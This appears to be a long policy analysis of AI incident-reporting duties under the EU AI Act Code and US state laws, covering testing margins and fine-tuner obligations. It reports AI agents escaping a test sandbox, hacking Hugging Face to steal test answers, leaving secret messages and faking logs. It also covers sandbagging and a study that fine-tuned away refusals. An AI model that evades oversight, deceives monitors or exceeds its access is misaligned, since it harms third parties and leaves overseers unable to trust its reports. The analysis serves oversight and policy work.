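The first report must give the incident's dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model, and the available evidence of the model's involvement. It must also describe the company's response and any action the company recommends to the authorities. The company can leave the analysis of root causes for a later report. That analysis covers the inputs and outputs that led to the incident, other contributing factors, and any safeguards that failed. If an attacker relied on a new scaffold, the AI Office should learn from this analysis how it worked.

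Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. An incident is resolved once the company has adopted measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. A company whose model weights were stolen might struggle to reach that point, since it can't get the copies back. The final report is due within 60 days of resolution, and the company must keep its records of the incident for at least five years.

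California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* describes the starting point more precisely than California's law does. New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has.

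Suppose engineers at a company find strong evidence of a critical safety incident on 3 May 2027, but a committee confirms it only on 17 May. The New York report is due on 6 May, because the engineers already had grounds for a reasonable belief. In California, the company might argue that it discovered the incident on 17 May, so its report was due on 1 June. The state could reply that the company discovered it on 3 May, so the report was due on 18 May.

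California and New York both require developers to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. As worded, the rule applies only after one of the four events listed as critical safety incidents has happened. It may therefore not cover a company that learns a criminal is about to attack a hospital with its model, though any sensible company would call the police anyway.

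The state reports can be very short. California and New York ask for the date, why the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Developers may amend a report when they learn more, but they don't have to. Arnold and Llerena consider this far too little information to explain a complicated incident.

### A network breach that hurts nobody

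A retailer runs a purchasing agent on a hosted frontier model. On Monday 7 June 2027, the retailer asks the agent to find the cheapest packaging. The agent reaches a French supplier's login page, exploits a flaw in it, moves through the supplier's internal network and copies price lists and some employee records. The supplier spends two days and €300,000 restoring its systems, but nobody is injured. On 10 June the supplier writes to the model's developer, which checks its logs and confirms that its model was involved. The developer has signed the Code, and all three state laws apply to it.

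Under the Code, the developer must decide whether this was a "serious" cybersecurity breach, a phrase the Code doesn't define. An attack that goes through a company's internal network and takes personal records probably qualifies. If it does, the first report is due by 15 June, and the first update by 13 July if the incident is still unresolved. If the developer resolves the incident on 30 June, the final report is due by 29 August.

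A developer that hadn't signed would face a harder legal question because it would have to apply Article 3(49) directly. It might argue that €300,000 isn't serious harm to property, but the copied employee records could still involve a breach of data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. The Act also doesn't set a fixed number of days for reporting.

California's definition gives a clearer answer, because the episode fits none of its four categories. Nobody touched the model's weights, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The agent may well have been out of the retailer's control, but it didn't injure anyone. It attacked the supplier but didn't deceive the developer. If the agent had disguised its commands to get past the developer's misuse filters, the deception category might apply, but only if the episode also showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

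The developer therefore has nothing to report in California. It also has nothing to report in New York or Illinois, which set a shorter deadline but use the same definition. If the breach had also switched off a safety system in the supplier's warehouse and injured a worker, the developer would probably have had to report a loss of control to all three states.

### Danger without harm

If a developer learns only that a new scaffold would let its model carry out an attack like the purchasing agent's, the discovery isn't a serious incident under the AI Act, because the scaffold hasn't yet led to any harm. It generally isn't a critical safety incident either. Yet the discovery may be more important than many reportable incidents, since it could affect everyone who uses the model.

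In the EU, the AI Office may still learn of the discovery through an updated Model Report, though more slowly than through an incident report. The states have no similar route for a released model that its developer hasn't modified.

This result is odd given why the states wanted incident reports. In SB 53's opening findings, the California Legislature says one purpose of reporting is to help the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. New York's findings contain almost the same sentence. Yet a developer that sees such a capability emerge does not have to report it unless the model also deceives the developer or causes enough harm.

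The deception category is the only one of the four that requires no injury or damage, probably because a developer relies on its monitoring to judge all the other risks. A model that can defeat the monitoring makes the developer's other evidence less trustworthy, even if it has done no harm so far. But the category has several conditions, and an agent with a powerful new scaffold may meet none of them, because it can become much better at hacking without hiding anything from its developer.

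The Code also uses a wider category, the "near miss", defined as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. A Signatory must consider information about near misses when it identifies a model's risks. Near misses can also be grounds for reviewing its safety framework or updating a Model Report. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) points out that the AI Act never mentions near misses, and compares the result to a two-tier system in which companies track many events and report only the most serious.

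A company doesn't have to report a near miss on its own. The AI Office may hear about it later, because a report on a serious incident must include any related patterns the company found in its monitoring, such as data on near misses. According to the recitals, companies need to collect this information early because the records that would explain a serious incident may be scattered or overwritten by the time they learn of it.

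Even this wider category probably doesn't cover every dangerous discovery. If the purchasing agent had reached the controls of a chemical plant and stopped there, that would be a near miss. But a researcher's test of the same agent on a sealed network doesn't fit the definition well, because no serious incident could have followed. The test would still matter under the Code as evidence about the model's capabilities.

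### What companies reported in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face was the first major test of these definitions. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI announced five days later that its agents were responsible. The agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, were taking an internal test of hacking ability. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests and put the agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment without internet access. According to Arnold and Llerena, the agents used an unknown software flaw to get online and then broke into Hugging Face's systems to obtain the test's answers.

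California's emergency officials decided that SB 53 didn't require a report on the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The news site added that the law hadn't covered similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta either.

Arnold and Llerena had found the question closer in July. They ruled out the three categories that require harm, but thought the deception category might apply. The agents had arguably deceived OpenAI by trying to pass its test with stolen answers, and OpenAI hadn't designed the test to produce that behaviour. The hardest condition to meet was a material increase in catastrophic risk, because the attack had injured nobody and done limited financial damage. It was also unclear at the time whether the agents had tried to hide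 what they were doing.

More evidence on that point came out in late August, after Snow's statement. Investigators from METR and the research organisation Redwood Research reported that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. Faked logs are much better evidence of deception than a stolen answer sheet. The state would still have had to show a higher catastrophic risk, but hundreds of agents joining an attack that nobody had ordered is at least some evidence of one. California therefore had good reason to look at the question again.

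OpenAI disclosed the attack to the European AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the AI Act required this disclosure, but that it may not require companies to report similar incidents in the future.

OpenAI also filed a serious incident report about a German wiki that its agents had taken over in the spring. The Commission confirmed the filing on 7 September, a few days after Reuters revealed the episode. Hennis doubts that the Act required a report. The wiki was dormant, nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed, and no published account identified a breach of fundamental rights law. He thinks OpenAI may have filed partly because a narrow reading of the law would have looked bad after the company had promised to disclose more. The Code also makes filing easier in doubtful cases, since its recitals state that a report "is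 not an admission of wrongdoing".

The Commission didn't reveal when it received the wiki report or which provision OpenAI had filed it under, so outsiders can't check whether the report was on time. Reuters had reported that OpenAI's leadership knew about the wiki for weeks before the company said anything publicly.

A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv in September that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as "RubyGems" (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, 2026). The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv presented the lack of a report as a failure to follow the rules, but noted that the Act isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident has to be before it must be reported. Because a report was filed on a dormant wiki but not on RubyGems, other developers have little guidance on where the threshold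 lies.

By October, the AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack and to Anthropic about a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. It had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty is that the Hugging Face attack happened inside a developer's own test and partly involved a model that wasn't on the market. The Code's reporting commitment covers "the entire model lifecycle", which favours the wider reading for Signatories.

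California's attorney general instead sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had misled the public about how unsafe its products were (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state can make that argument whether or not the attack was a critical safety incident.

### What California receives and will publish

Developers and members of the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents through California's online portal, according to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Large developers can also use the portal to send their summaries of risks from internal use. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' incident reports, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

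A researcher could use the portal to warn the state about a dangerous scaffold. The reporting form must include a question about why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, though, and the researcher would usually have no good answer. The office could still read the warning, but it would have no duty to act on it.

The public can't obtain the incident reports through a records request, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. The office or the attorney general can pass them to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering risks such as the loss of trade secrets. This secrecy makes it hard to know whether the law is working. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

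The first official figures should come in the office's yearly summary, which SB 53 requires from January 2027. The office will send the Legislature and the governor anonymised, combined information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. It must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

The summary may contain very little. If the office keeps to its view of the Hugging Face attack, the best-known AI incident of 2026, the attack won't count as a critical safety incident and needn't appear. Anonymity will also be difficult, because there are so few frontier developers that even a brief description of an incident could identify the company. A low number of incidents would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that models were safe, that the definition was too narrow or that companies weren't reporting.

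New York's first yearly report, due from January 2028, could be more useful because it must include anything the state's new office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, as well as any changes to the law the office recommends. The office could therefore discuss scaffolds that make released models more dangerous, even if those scaffolds haven't caused an incident.

### Should more events be reportable?

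In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had opposed an earlier and stricter California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack.

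Arnold and Llerena's more detailed proposal would require reports of model theft or loss of control over a model, even if nobody is harmed. It would also base the duty to report on how much the government and the public could learn about risk from an event. Reportable events could include unexpected behaviour, failures of safety measures, and signs of advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and hacking. A scaffold that let a released model take over a well-defended network would probably qualify.

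They argue that current law gets the order wrong. To know whether the deception category applies, the state needs to know whether a model was really deceptive and how much it raised the risk of a catastrophe. An incident report should help answer those questions, so they are poor conditions for requiring one.

The main objection to a wider duty is that it could produce too many reports. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the state doesn't read SB 53 as covering every cyber incident at an AI company. Companies constantly deal with attempted attacks and misbehaving agents, and people constantly publish new scaffolds. If every improvement on a hacking test led to a report, a small state office could easily miss the few that mattered. Reporting might also take up engineers' time in the first days of a real emergency.

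Arnold and Llerena try to limit that burden. For most incidents, they would accept later or periodic reports and let companies combine and anonymise them. If a quick report would interfere with stopping the harm, the company could send a simple notice first and the details afterwards. The Code already works a little like this, since it lets a company cover similar incidents that occur close together in one report and leave the root causes until later.

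The state would still have to sort the reports it received. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi, Singer, Bateman and others (2026) treat this sorting as one of the main choices California faces in applying SB 53. They also argue that the state will need to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Governor Newsom announced further steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in November (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

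SB 53 already requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. To limit the number of reports about capability gains after release, California could require one only when a developer learns that a released model has reached a threshold it hadn't reached at release. Developers would then have to report a scaffold that changed their conclusion about a model's hacking ability, but not one that only added a few points to its programming score.

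Such a rule would share a weakness that Arnold and Llerena identify in reporting duties based on risk assessments. A company that has to report only what its own tests find has a reason to test less if no law sets a minimum standard for those tests. The duty would therefore need to cover credible results from outside researchers, and it would work much better alongside a duty to keep testing released models.

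## Testing before release for what others may build later

Besides reassessing its model when a new scaffold appears, a developer can estimate before release how capable the model might become in other people's hands. The Code requires Signatories to do this by testing the model at least as hard as its likely misusers would, then leaving a safety margin for what the tests missed and for what others may invent later. New York's legislature passed a related testing requirement in June 2025, then dropped it in early 2026.

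### How hard testers have to try

For a full risk assessment, Appendix 3.2 of the Code (Samwald and colleagues) requires a Signatory to elicit the model's capabilities with at least state-of-the-art techniques, such as fine-tuning the model, improving the prompts, and adjusting the run-time computing, scaffold and tools. The techniques must also reduce the risk that the model deceives its testers, for example by doing badly on purpose (sandbagging).

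One of the appendix's two minimum requirements is that testers must match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in the company's own risk scenarios. If a scenario involves a criminal group with skilled programmers and money for long runs, a quick test with a short prompt isn't enough. But the company writes the scenarios, so it can justify a weaker test by imagining weaker attackers.

The Code's rules on protecting model weights define "non-state external threats" as groups comparable to about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. Testers don't have to assume the same attackers, but a company that guards its weights against such a group would struggle to explain why the group wouldn't also put effort into misusing the model.

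Testers must also match the context in which the company expects people to use the model. That includes scaffolds planned or considered for the model. It also includes scaffolds that people already use with similar models, if the company knows about them and can't rule out a similar use of its own model. A company launching a programming model should therefore test it in something equivalent to the agent software that programmers already use with rival models.

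In the hypothetical case, whether the company complied depends on what existed when it ran the test. If people were already running a rival's model in software that kept notes and shared out work, and the company knew it, the company should have tested its own model in similar software. If the programmer was the first to think of it, the company could have fully followed Appendix 3.2 and still recorded a failure.

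The Code's glossary defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, which goes beyond best practice, so a company can't excuse a weak test by showing that its competitors' tests are equally weak. But the forefront at the time of the test doesn't include techniques invented later.

Signatories do have to look ahead a little. Measure 3.1 requires them to gather information that isn't tied to one model, and its examples include forecasts of algorithmic efficiency and computing use. Signatories must use this information when designing their tests. For example, a company that expects token prices to halve within a year could test its model with twice the budget that attackers can afford today.

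### A margin for what the tests miss

Measure 4.1 requires a company to define measurable levels of capability, called systemic risk tiers, and to explain how it uses them to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The company must include a safety margin that accounts for possible "capability improvements after the time of assessment", as well as under-elicitation and the chance that safeguards will fail. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but gives no number.

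Suppose a company measures its model's hacking ability by the longest task the model can reliably complete, counted in the hours an expert would need. The company has decided that 16 hours or more would be unacceptable with its current safeguards. In testing, the model reaches 4 hours. The company multiplies this by 1.5 because it suspects that its testers missed some ability, and by 2 because it expects better scaffolds and cheaper tokens to double the result before the next full assessment. The adjusted result is 12 hours, which is below the limit, so the company releases the model.

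A few months later, an outsider publishes agent software that triples the model's result instead of doubling it. The company was right about everything else:

| | Company's estimate | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Ability the testers missed | × 1.5 | × 1.5 |
| Gains after the assessment | × 2 | × 3 |
| Ability after these gains | 12 hours | 18 hours |
| Compared with the 16-hour limit | Below | Above |

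The company had left room for the result to grow fourfold, but it grew by a factor of 4.5. The company would have to discover this through its monitoring and then reassess.

In AISI's hacking tests, a larger token budget raised the reliable task length from about 2 hours to about 14, which suggests that such a gain is realistic. If the company had used the larger budget in its own tests, the results would already include that gain. The margin would then be more reliable, because it would only have to cover any further gains.

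A company could choose a much wider margin, but if it allowed for a sevenfold gain, it could release only models that scored below about 2.3 hours and would have to hold back the 4-hour model or add safeguards. That would be a large sacrifice if the gain never came, and METR's tests of Claude Code and Codex found no gain.

The Code suggests choosing a number by considering the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A company could compare its past test results with the best results anyone later got from the same models. This would be much better than guessing, but a company with only five or six past models would learn little about rare, very large gains, which matter most for safety.

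### The testing clause that New York dropped

New York's lawmakers took a more direct approach in the version of the RAISE Act they passed in June 2025. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required a large developer to have a written safety and security protocol before deploying a frontier model. The protocol had to describe "in detail" how the developer tested for an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths from a weapon built with the model's help. The testing also had to address whether the model could be modified, run with more computing power, or "combined with other software" in a way that increased the risk.

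Those three possibilities correspond closely to fine-tuning, run-time computing and scaffolds. The clause also covered misuse, loss of control, and use of the model to create another frontier model. In an earlier New York State Senate print of the bill, the clause was a separate item. Lawmakers later merged it with the general description of testing.

The clause set no minimum standard for the tests, so a developer could have described a poor one, but it would have needed some test to describe. The bill also prohibited deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a developer had found that ordinary agent software made its model that dangerous, it couldn't lawfully have released the model without first reducing the risk.

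Senate Bill 8828, the amendment Governor Hochul signed in March 2026, repealed the entire article and replaced it with a new one. The comparison below uses the two texts published by the New York State Senate.

| June 2025 bill | 2026 amendment |
|---|---|
| Describe in detail the tests for an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Describe in detail how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk |
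| Cover whether the model could be modified to increase the risk | No equivalent |
| Cover running the model with more computing | No equivalent |
| Cover combining the model with other software | No equivalent |
| Cover use of the model to create another frontier model | No equivalent |
| Cover misuse and evasion of control | No separate testing item, but both appear in the definition of catastrophic risk |
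| Keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests | Publish summaries of risk assessments and their results |
| Review the protocol yearly for changes in the models' capabilities and in best practice | Review the framework yearly, with no stated subjects |
| Don't deploy if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No equivalent |

The nearest replacement is the item on thresholds. A developer can satisfy it by explaining how it tests the model in its own scaffold, without considering what other people might add. The phrase "combination with other software" is still in the definition of "deploy" and in an exception for harm to which the model didn't materially contribute, but neither requires a test.

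The June 2025 bill also required developers' yearly reviews to consider "any changes to the capabilities of their frontier models", which could well have included changes caused by other people's software after release. The amendment dropped this requirement, so developers must still review their frameworks each year but can decide what to consider.

The old clause may have been in force for about a week, which can hardly have mattered in practice. According to San Francisco Public Press, the original act would take effect on 19 March 2026 unless the amendment was in place by then. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* dates Hochul's signature to 27 March.

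### Why the clause disappeared

Officials said publicly that they wanted to match California's law. In New York, a governor can agree to sign a bill on the condition that lawmakers later pass negotiated changes, called chapter amendments. Lapowsky, in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, reported that Hochul opened the negotiations by proposing to replace the bill's entire text with California's. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, she reportedly threatened a veto if lawmakers refused.

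Hochul said when she signed the bill that it created a "unified benchmark" among the leading technology states (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment for "reducing patchwork policy". State senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the bill's two sponsors, told San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office had insisted on California's approach. He also described heavy pressure from venture capital firms. Hochul's spokesperson told Lapowsky that campaign donations don't influence the governor's decisions.

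None of these explanations addresses the testing clause. It was probably dropped because California's text had no similar clause and the sponsors used their bargaining power on other provisions. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) lists the provisions they won back, including the 72-hour deadline for incident reports and the requirement to describe safety plans in detail. Its list of losses includes the ban on unsafe releases but not the testing clause. Lapowsky's and San Francisco Public Press's lists of the main changes also omit the clause.

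The clause didn't contradict anything in SB 53. A developer could have added a section on later modifications to the framework it already publishes for California, and used the same document in both states. Uniform rules save companies work, but that is therefore a weak argument against the clause.

Without it, none of the three state laws expressly requires a developer to test for what others might add to its model. Large developers must explain how they incorporate industry best practices into their frameworks, so they could have to address thorough elicitation if it becomes standard. New York's new office could probably also issue regulations requiring developers to disclose whether they test their models in other people's scaffolds, though it's less clear that it could require them to run the tests.

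### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI carried out this kind of test in 2025, before releasing its gpt-oss open-weight models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe trying to make the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. Developers of earlier open-weight models had often reported how frequently the released version refused unsafe requests, but that rate is of little use for judging a model that users can train to stop refusing.

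The researchers imagined an attacker with good engineers, suitable training data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none, with little loss of general ability. They then trained one version to do biology tasks with a web browser and another to solve hacking puzzles with a browser and a command line.

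They compared the results with those of OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had placed below "High" capability in both fields. A model at the "High" level would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. They also compared the biology results with those of three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

In biology, the training clearly improved the model's scores, partly because the model no longer refused to answer. It still scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own tests, and on that one it led by one point. It generally beat the other open-weight models, though often by a small amount. In further tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

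Modifying the model barely changed its hacking results. It stayed below o3 and completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. Letting it choose between several possible next steps also added little. The researchers estimated that reaching 75% success on the professional-level puzzles would take an attacker 367 attempts per puzzle. That many attempts may be practical for someone privately searching public code for flaws, but would probably expose an attacker on a live network.

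OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that the modified model had not reached the High level in either field. OpenAI then released the models.

The study is good evidence about fine-tuning, since few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods, but weaker evidence about scaffolds. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used simple scaffolds, even though earlier research had found that software that tracks progress and delegates work to other agents can improve results. The programmer's software in the hypothetical case is much like this. Most of the failures in the hacking tests were general, such as wasting time, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches. A better scaffold might have prevented some of them.

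The study did more than the minimum in Appendix 3.2 on fine-tuning but may have fallen short of it on scaffolds, because attackers could read the same research. The study is also hard for outsiders to check. METR and SecureBio gave feedback on it, but OpenAI published only a general description of its training methods and, understandably, kept the modified weights private.

Comparing new models with existing ones is also a problem, because if every developer releases a model only slightly more dangerous than the last, each can call the added risk small while the total keeps growing. Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves and recommend also considering the absolute level of risk. They expected that even small open-weight models could reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace. Open-weight models have improved a great deal since August 2025, so repeating the study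 on a current one could easily give a different result.

### Can good testing replace reassessment?

A developer might argue that thorough enough testing before release makes later reassessment a waste of effort. This argument has some merit. Many of the measured gains, including Opus 4.5's in Claude Code, came from methods that were already available. The gpt-oss hacking results also suggest that when a developer has already trained a model heavily for a skill, more training of the same kind may add little.

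But testers can include only methods they know about. Nobody could have tested a model with chain-of-thought prompting, for example, before someone had thought of it. The effects of existing software can also be hard to predict, since the scaffold that worked best for Opus 4.1 was the wrong one for Opus 4.5. And there are too many combinations of scaffolds, prompts and budgets to try them all.

Appendix 3.2 compares the testers with the relevant misuse actors, so a test can also become inadequate after release if falling token prices let those actors afford longer runs.

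Thorough testing before release should make surprises rarer, but it is not a reason to stop reassessing. Under the Code, a company that has met Appendix 3.2 and left a margin must still reassess if it has reasonable grounds to think its justification no longer holds.

Reassessment can't bring back the weights of an open-weight model, so most of the protection has to come from the testing and the margin before release. A new assessment could still help the developer warn others or decide whether to publish its next model. The margin also has to last much longer. In the numerical example, the company expected gains to double the model's result before the next full assessment. If that took six months and the gains continued at the same rate for two years, the 4-hour model would reach 96 hours, six times the limit. The gains would probably slow down well before then, but if they didn't, the company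 couldn't withdraw the model.

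## When someone else fine-tunes the model

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it for dangerous tasks because it knew other people could do the same after release. When somebody does, the result is a model the original developer didn't make and may never see. The duties to assess and report on it could stay with that developer, pass to the person who did the fine-tuning, or lapse. In the EU, which of these happens depends mainly on how much computing power the modifier used. The American state laws are less clear.

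### When a modifier becomes a provider

According to a recital to the AI Act, fine-tuning a general-purpose model can produce a new one, but the Act doesn't specify when the person who does this becomes the new model's provider. Under the European Commission's July 2025 *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The "indicative criterion" for such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

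The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, but the European Commission will base its enforcement on them. It has promised to review them as technology and markets change. In April 2026, the Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* still presented the 2025 guidelines as current.

Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. The threshold for a fine-tuner to become a provider is then 10^26 operations. A fine-tune that uses 1% of the original compute takes 3 × 10^24 operations, or 3% of the threshold.

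The European Commission gives formulas for estimating training compute. At six operations per weight per token, training a model with a trillion weights on 50 trillion tokens takes 3 × 10^26 operations. The 1% fine-tune would use 500 billion tokens, while reaching the threshold would take nearly 17 trillion. On a thousand H100 chips running at half their peak speed, the 1% fine-tune would take about 70 days, and reaching the threshold would take more than six years.

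Many developers don't publish how much computing they used. If a modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a fallback threshold of a third of 10^25 operations (about 3.3 × 10^24) for an original model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model.

For very large models, the fallback is much stricter than the ordinary line:

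| Fine-tune of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations | Operations used | Over the ordinary line (10^26)? | Over the fallback line (3.3 × 10^24)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the original | 3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 2% of the original | 6 × 10^24 | No | Yes |
| 20% of the original | 6 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 40% of the original | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

A company planning the 2% fine-tune therefore has good reason to estimate the size of the original training run. The original developer could make this unnecessary by telling its customers the figure.

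The Commission expected few modifiers to cross the threshold in 2025 and called the criterion "primarily forward-looking". Cursor's Composer 2 already seems to be well past it. An estimate by Cursor's vice president implies that the company used about three times as much computing as Moonshot had, which would be about nine times the threshold. In that case, Cursor would be the provider of a new model if it offers Composer 2 in the EU.

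The compute criterion for modifiers is only indicative, which leaves some room for exceptions. The underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's systemic risk, and a fine-tune using 1% of the original compute could do that if it taught the model to attack power grids. The European Commission also says that it will always have to assess individual cases. However, it expressly allowed exceptions in both directions to its criterion for what counts as a general-purpose model, and it didn't do so for modifiers. According to its *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute. A modifier who uses less could reasonably rely on that answer.

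### What the modifier then owes

Anyone who modifies a model enough to count as a provider under the EU AI Act has to write technical documentation only for the modification, and a copyright policy and public summary of training data only for the data they added. A modifier based outside the EU normally also needs an authorised representative there. Using a fine-tuned model for a new purpose can bring separate duties under the rules for AI systems. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, gives the example of a system that someone moves from an ordinary use to a high-risk one.

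If the original model carries systemic risk, the European Commission presumes that the modified model does too. The modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must then meet the safety duties in Article 55.

Those duties are hard to limit to the modification. A company can list its new training data separately, but it can't separately test how well the changed part of a model hacks, because the old and new training affect the same weights. The European Commission's guidelines explicitly apply the limit only to documentation, copyright and data summaries. The Commission's FAQ describes a significant modifier's duty as documenting the changes and the new data. That is a fair summary for an ordinary model, but it would mislead someone who had heavily modified a model with systemic risk.

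When the modifier notifies the Commission, it can argue that its model doesn't match the most advanced models and so shouldn't be classified as a systemic risk. This argument gets easier to make as the base model ages, because the Commission compares the modified model with the most advanced models at the time. The modifier can't rely on its safeguards to make this argument, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage systemic risk rather than as evidence that there is none.

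### Whose development counts

The original provider can't become the provider of a new model by fine-tuning its own. The European Commission counts a model's lifecycle from the large pre-training run that gives the model its general abilities. Any later development by the provider, or by someone acting on its behalf, is part of the same lifecycle, even after release. The law firm Orrick compared the Commission's guidelines with an April 2025 working paper and notes in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) that the final version explicitly applies the one-third threshold only to downstream actors.

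A provider could therefore double the compute used to train its model, and it would still legally be the same model. The provider must still assess and reduce systemic risks continuously throughout the model's lifecycle. For models released before August 2025, the Commission applies the August 2027 deadline throughout their lifecycle. On that reading, a provider keeps the later deadline even if it fine-tunes such a model heavily in 2026. If someone else did the same fine-tuning and exceeded the threshold, they would be releasing a new model and would have to comply at once.

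No one is clearly required to assess an outsider's 1% fine-tune. The outsider isn't a provider, and the work isn't part of the original provider's lifecycle because the outsider didn't do it on that provider's behalf.

The Commission's reason for the one-third threshold suggests a partial answer. It considers that the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee the change in systemic risk" from modifications above the threshold. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications and should account for them in its own assessment. The Commission doesn't say this explicitly, but it is consistent with the Code, which lists fine-tuning among the techniques for testing a model and requires monitoring after release.

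The assumption that small modifications are foreseeable is doubtful, though. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's own research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) knew of no technique for calculating in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning might change a model's behaviour, and they doubted that anyone would develop one soon. A worst-case test like OpenAI's is a reasonable substitute, but it covers only the kinds of fine-tuning that the testers think of.

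The thresholds can also leave a systemic-risk model without an obvious provider. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations, below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25, and a modifier then adds 30%, or 2.4 × 10^24. The European Commission includes the computing that produced the original weights, so the total is 1.04 × 10^25. The new model exceeds the systemic-risk threshold, but the modifier is below the one-third threshold for counting as its provider. The Commission would probably have to make an exception to that criterion for the modifier.

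### Two readings of SB 53

California's law has no one-third line. Instead, whether a fine-tuner has any duties depends on how two definitions in SB 53 fit together.

The California Legislature set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any fine-tuning or other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model, or begun to, and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet that threshold.

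On the narrow reading, a person is a frontier developer only if they personally use more than 10^26 operations. Someone who adds 3 × 10^24 operations to a model that someone else trained with 3 × 10^26 therefore isn't a frontier developer.

On the broad reading, the original training run counts toward the fine-tuner's computing total, whoever carried it out, so the total is 3.03 × 10^26 operations. The fine-tuner has also "trained" the model in the ordinary sense, since fine-tuning is a form of training. Even a very small company would then have to publish a transparency report when it deployed the fine-tuned model, and report critical safety incidents.

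| Original training | Fine-tuner adds | Frontier developer on the narrow reading? | On the broad reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^24 | No | Yes |
| 6 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 6 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

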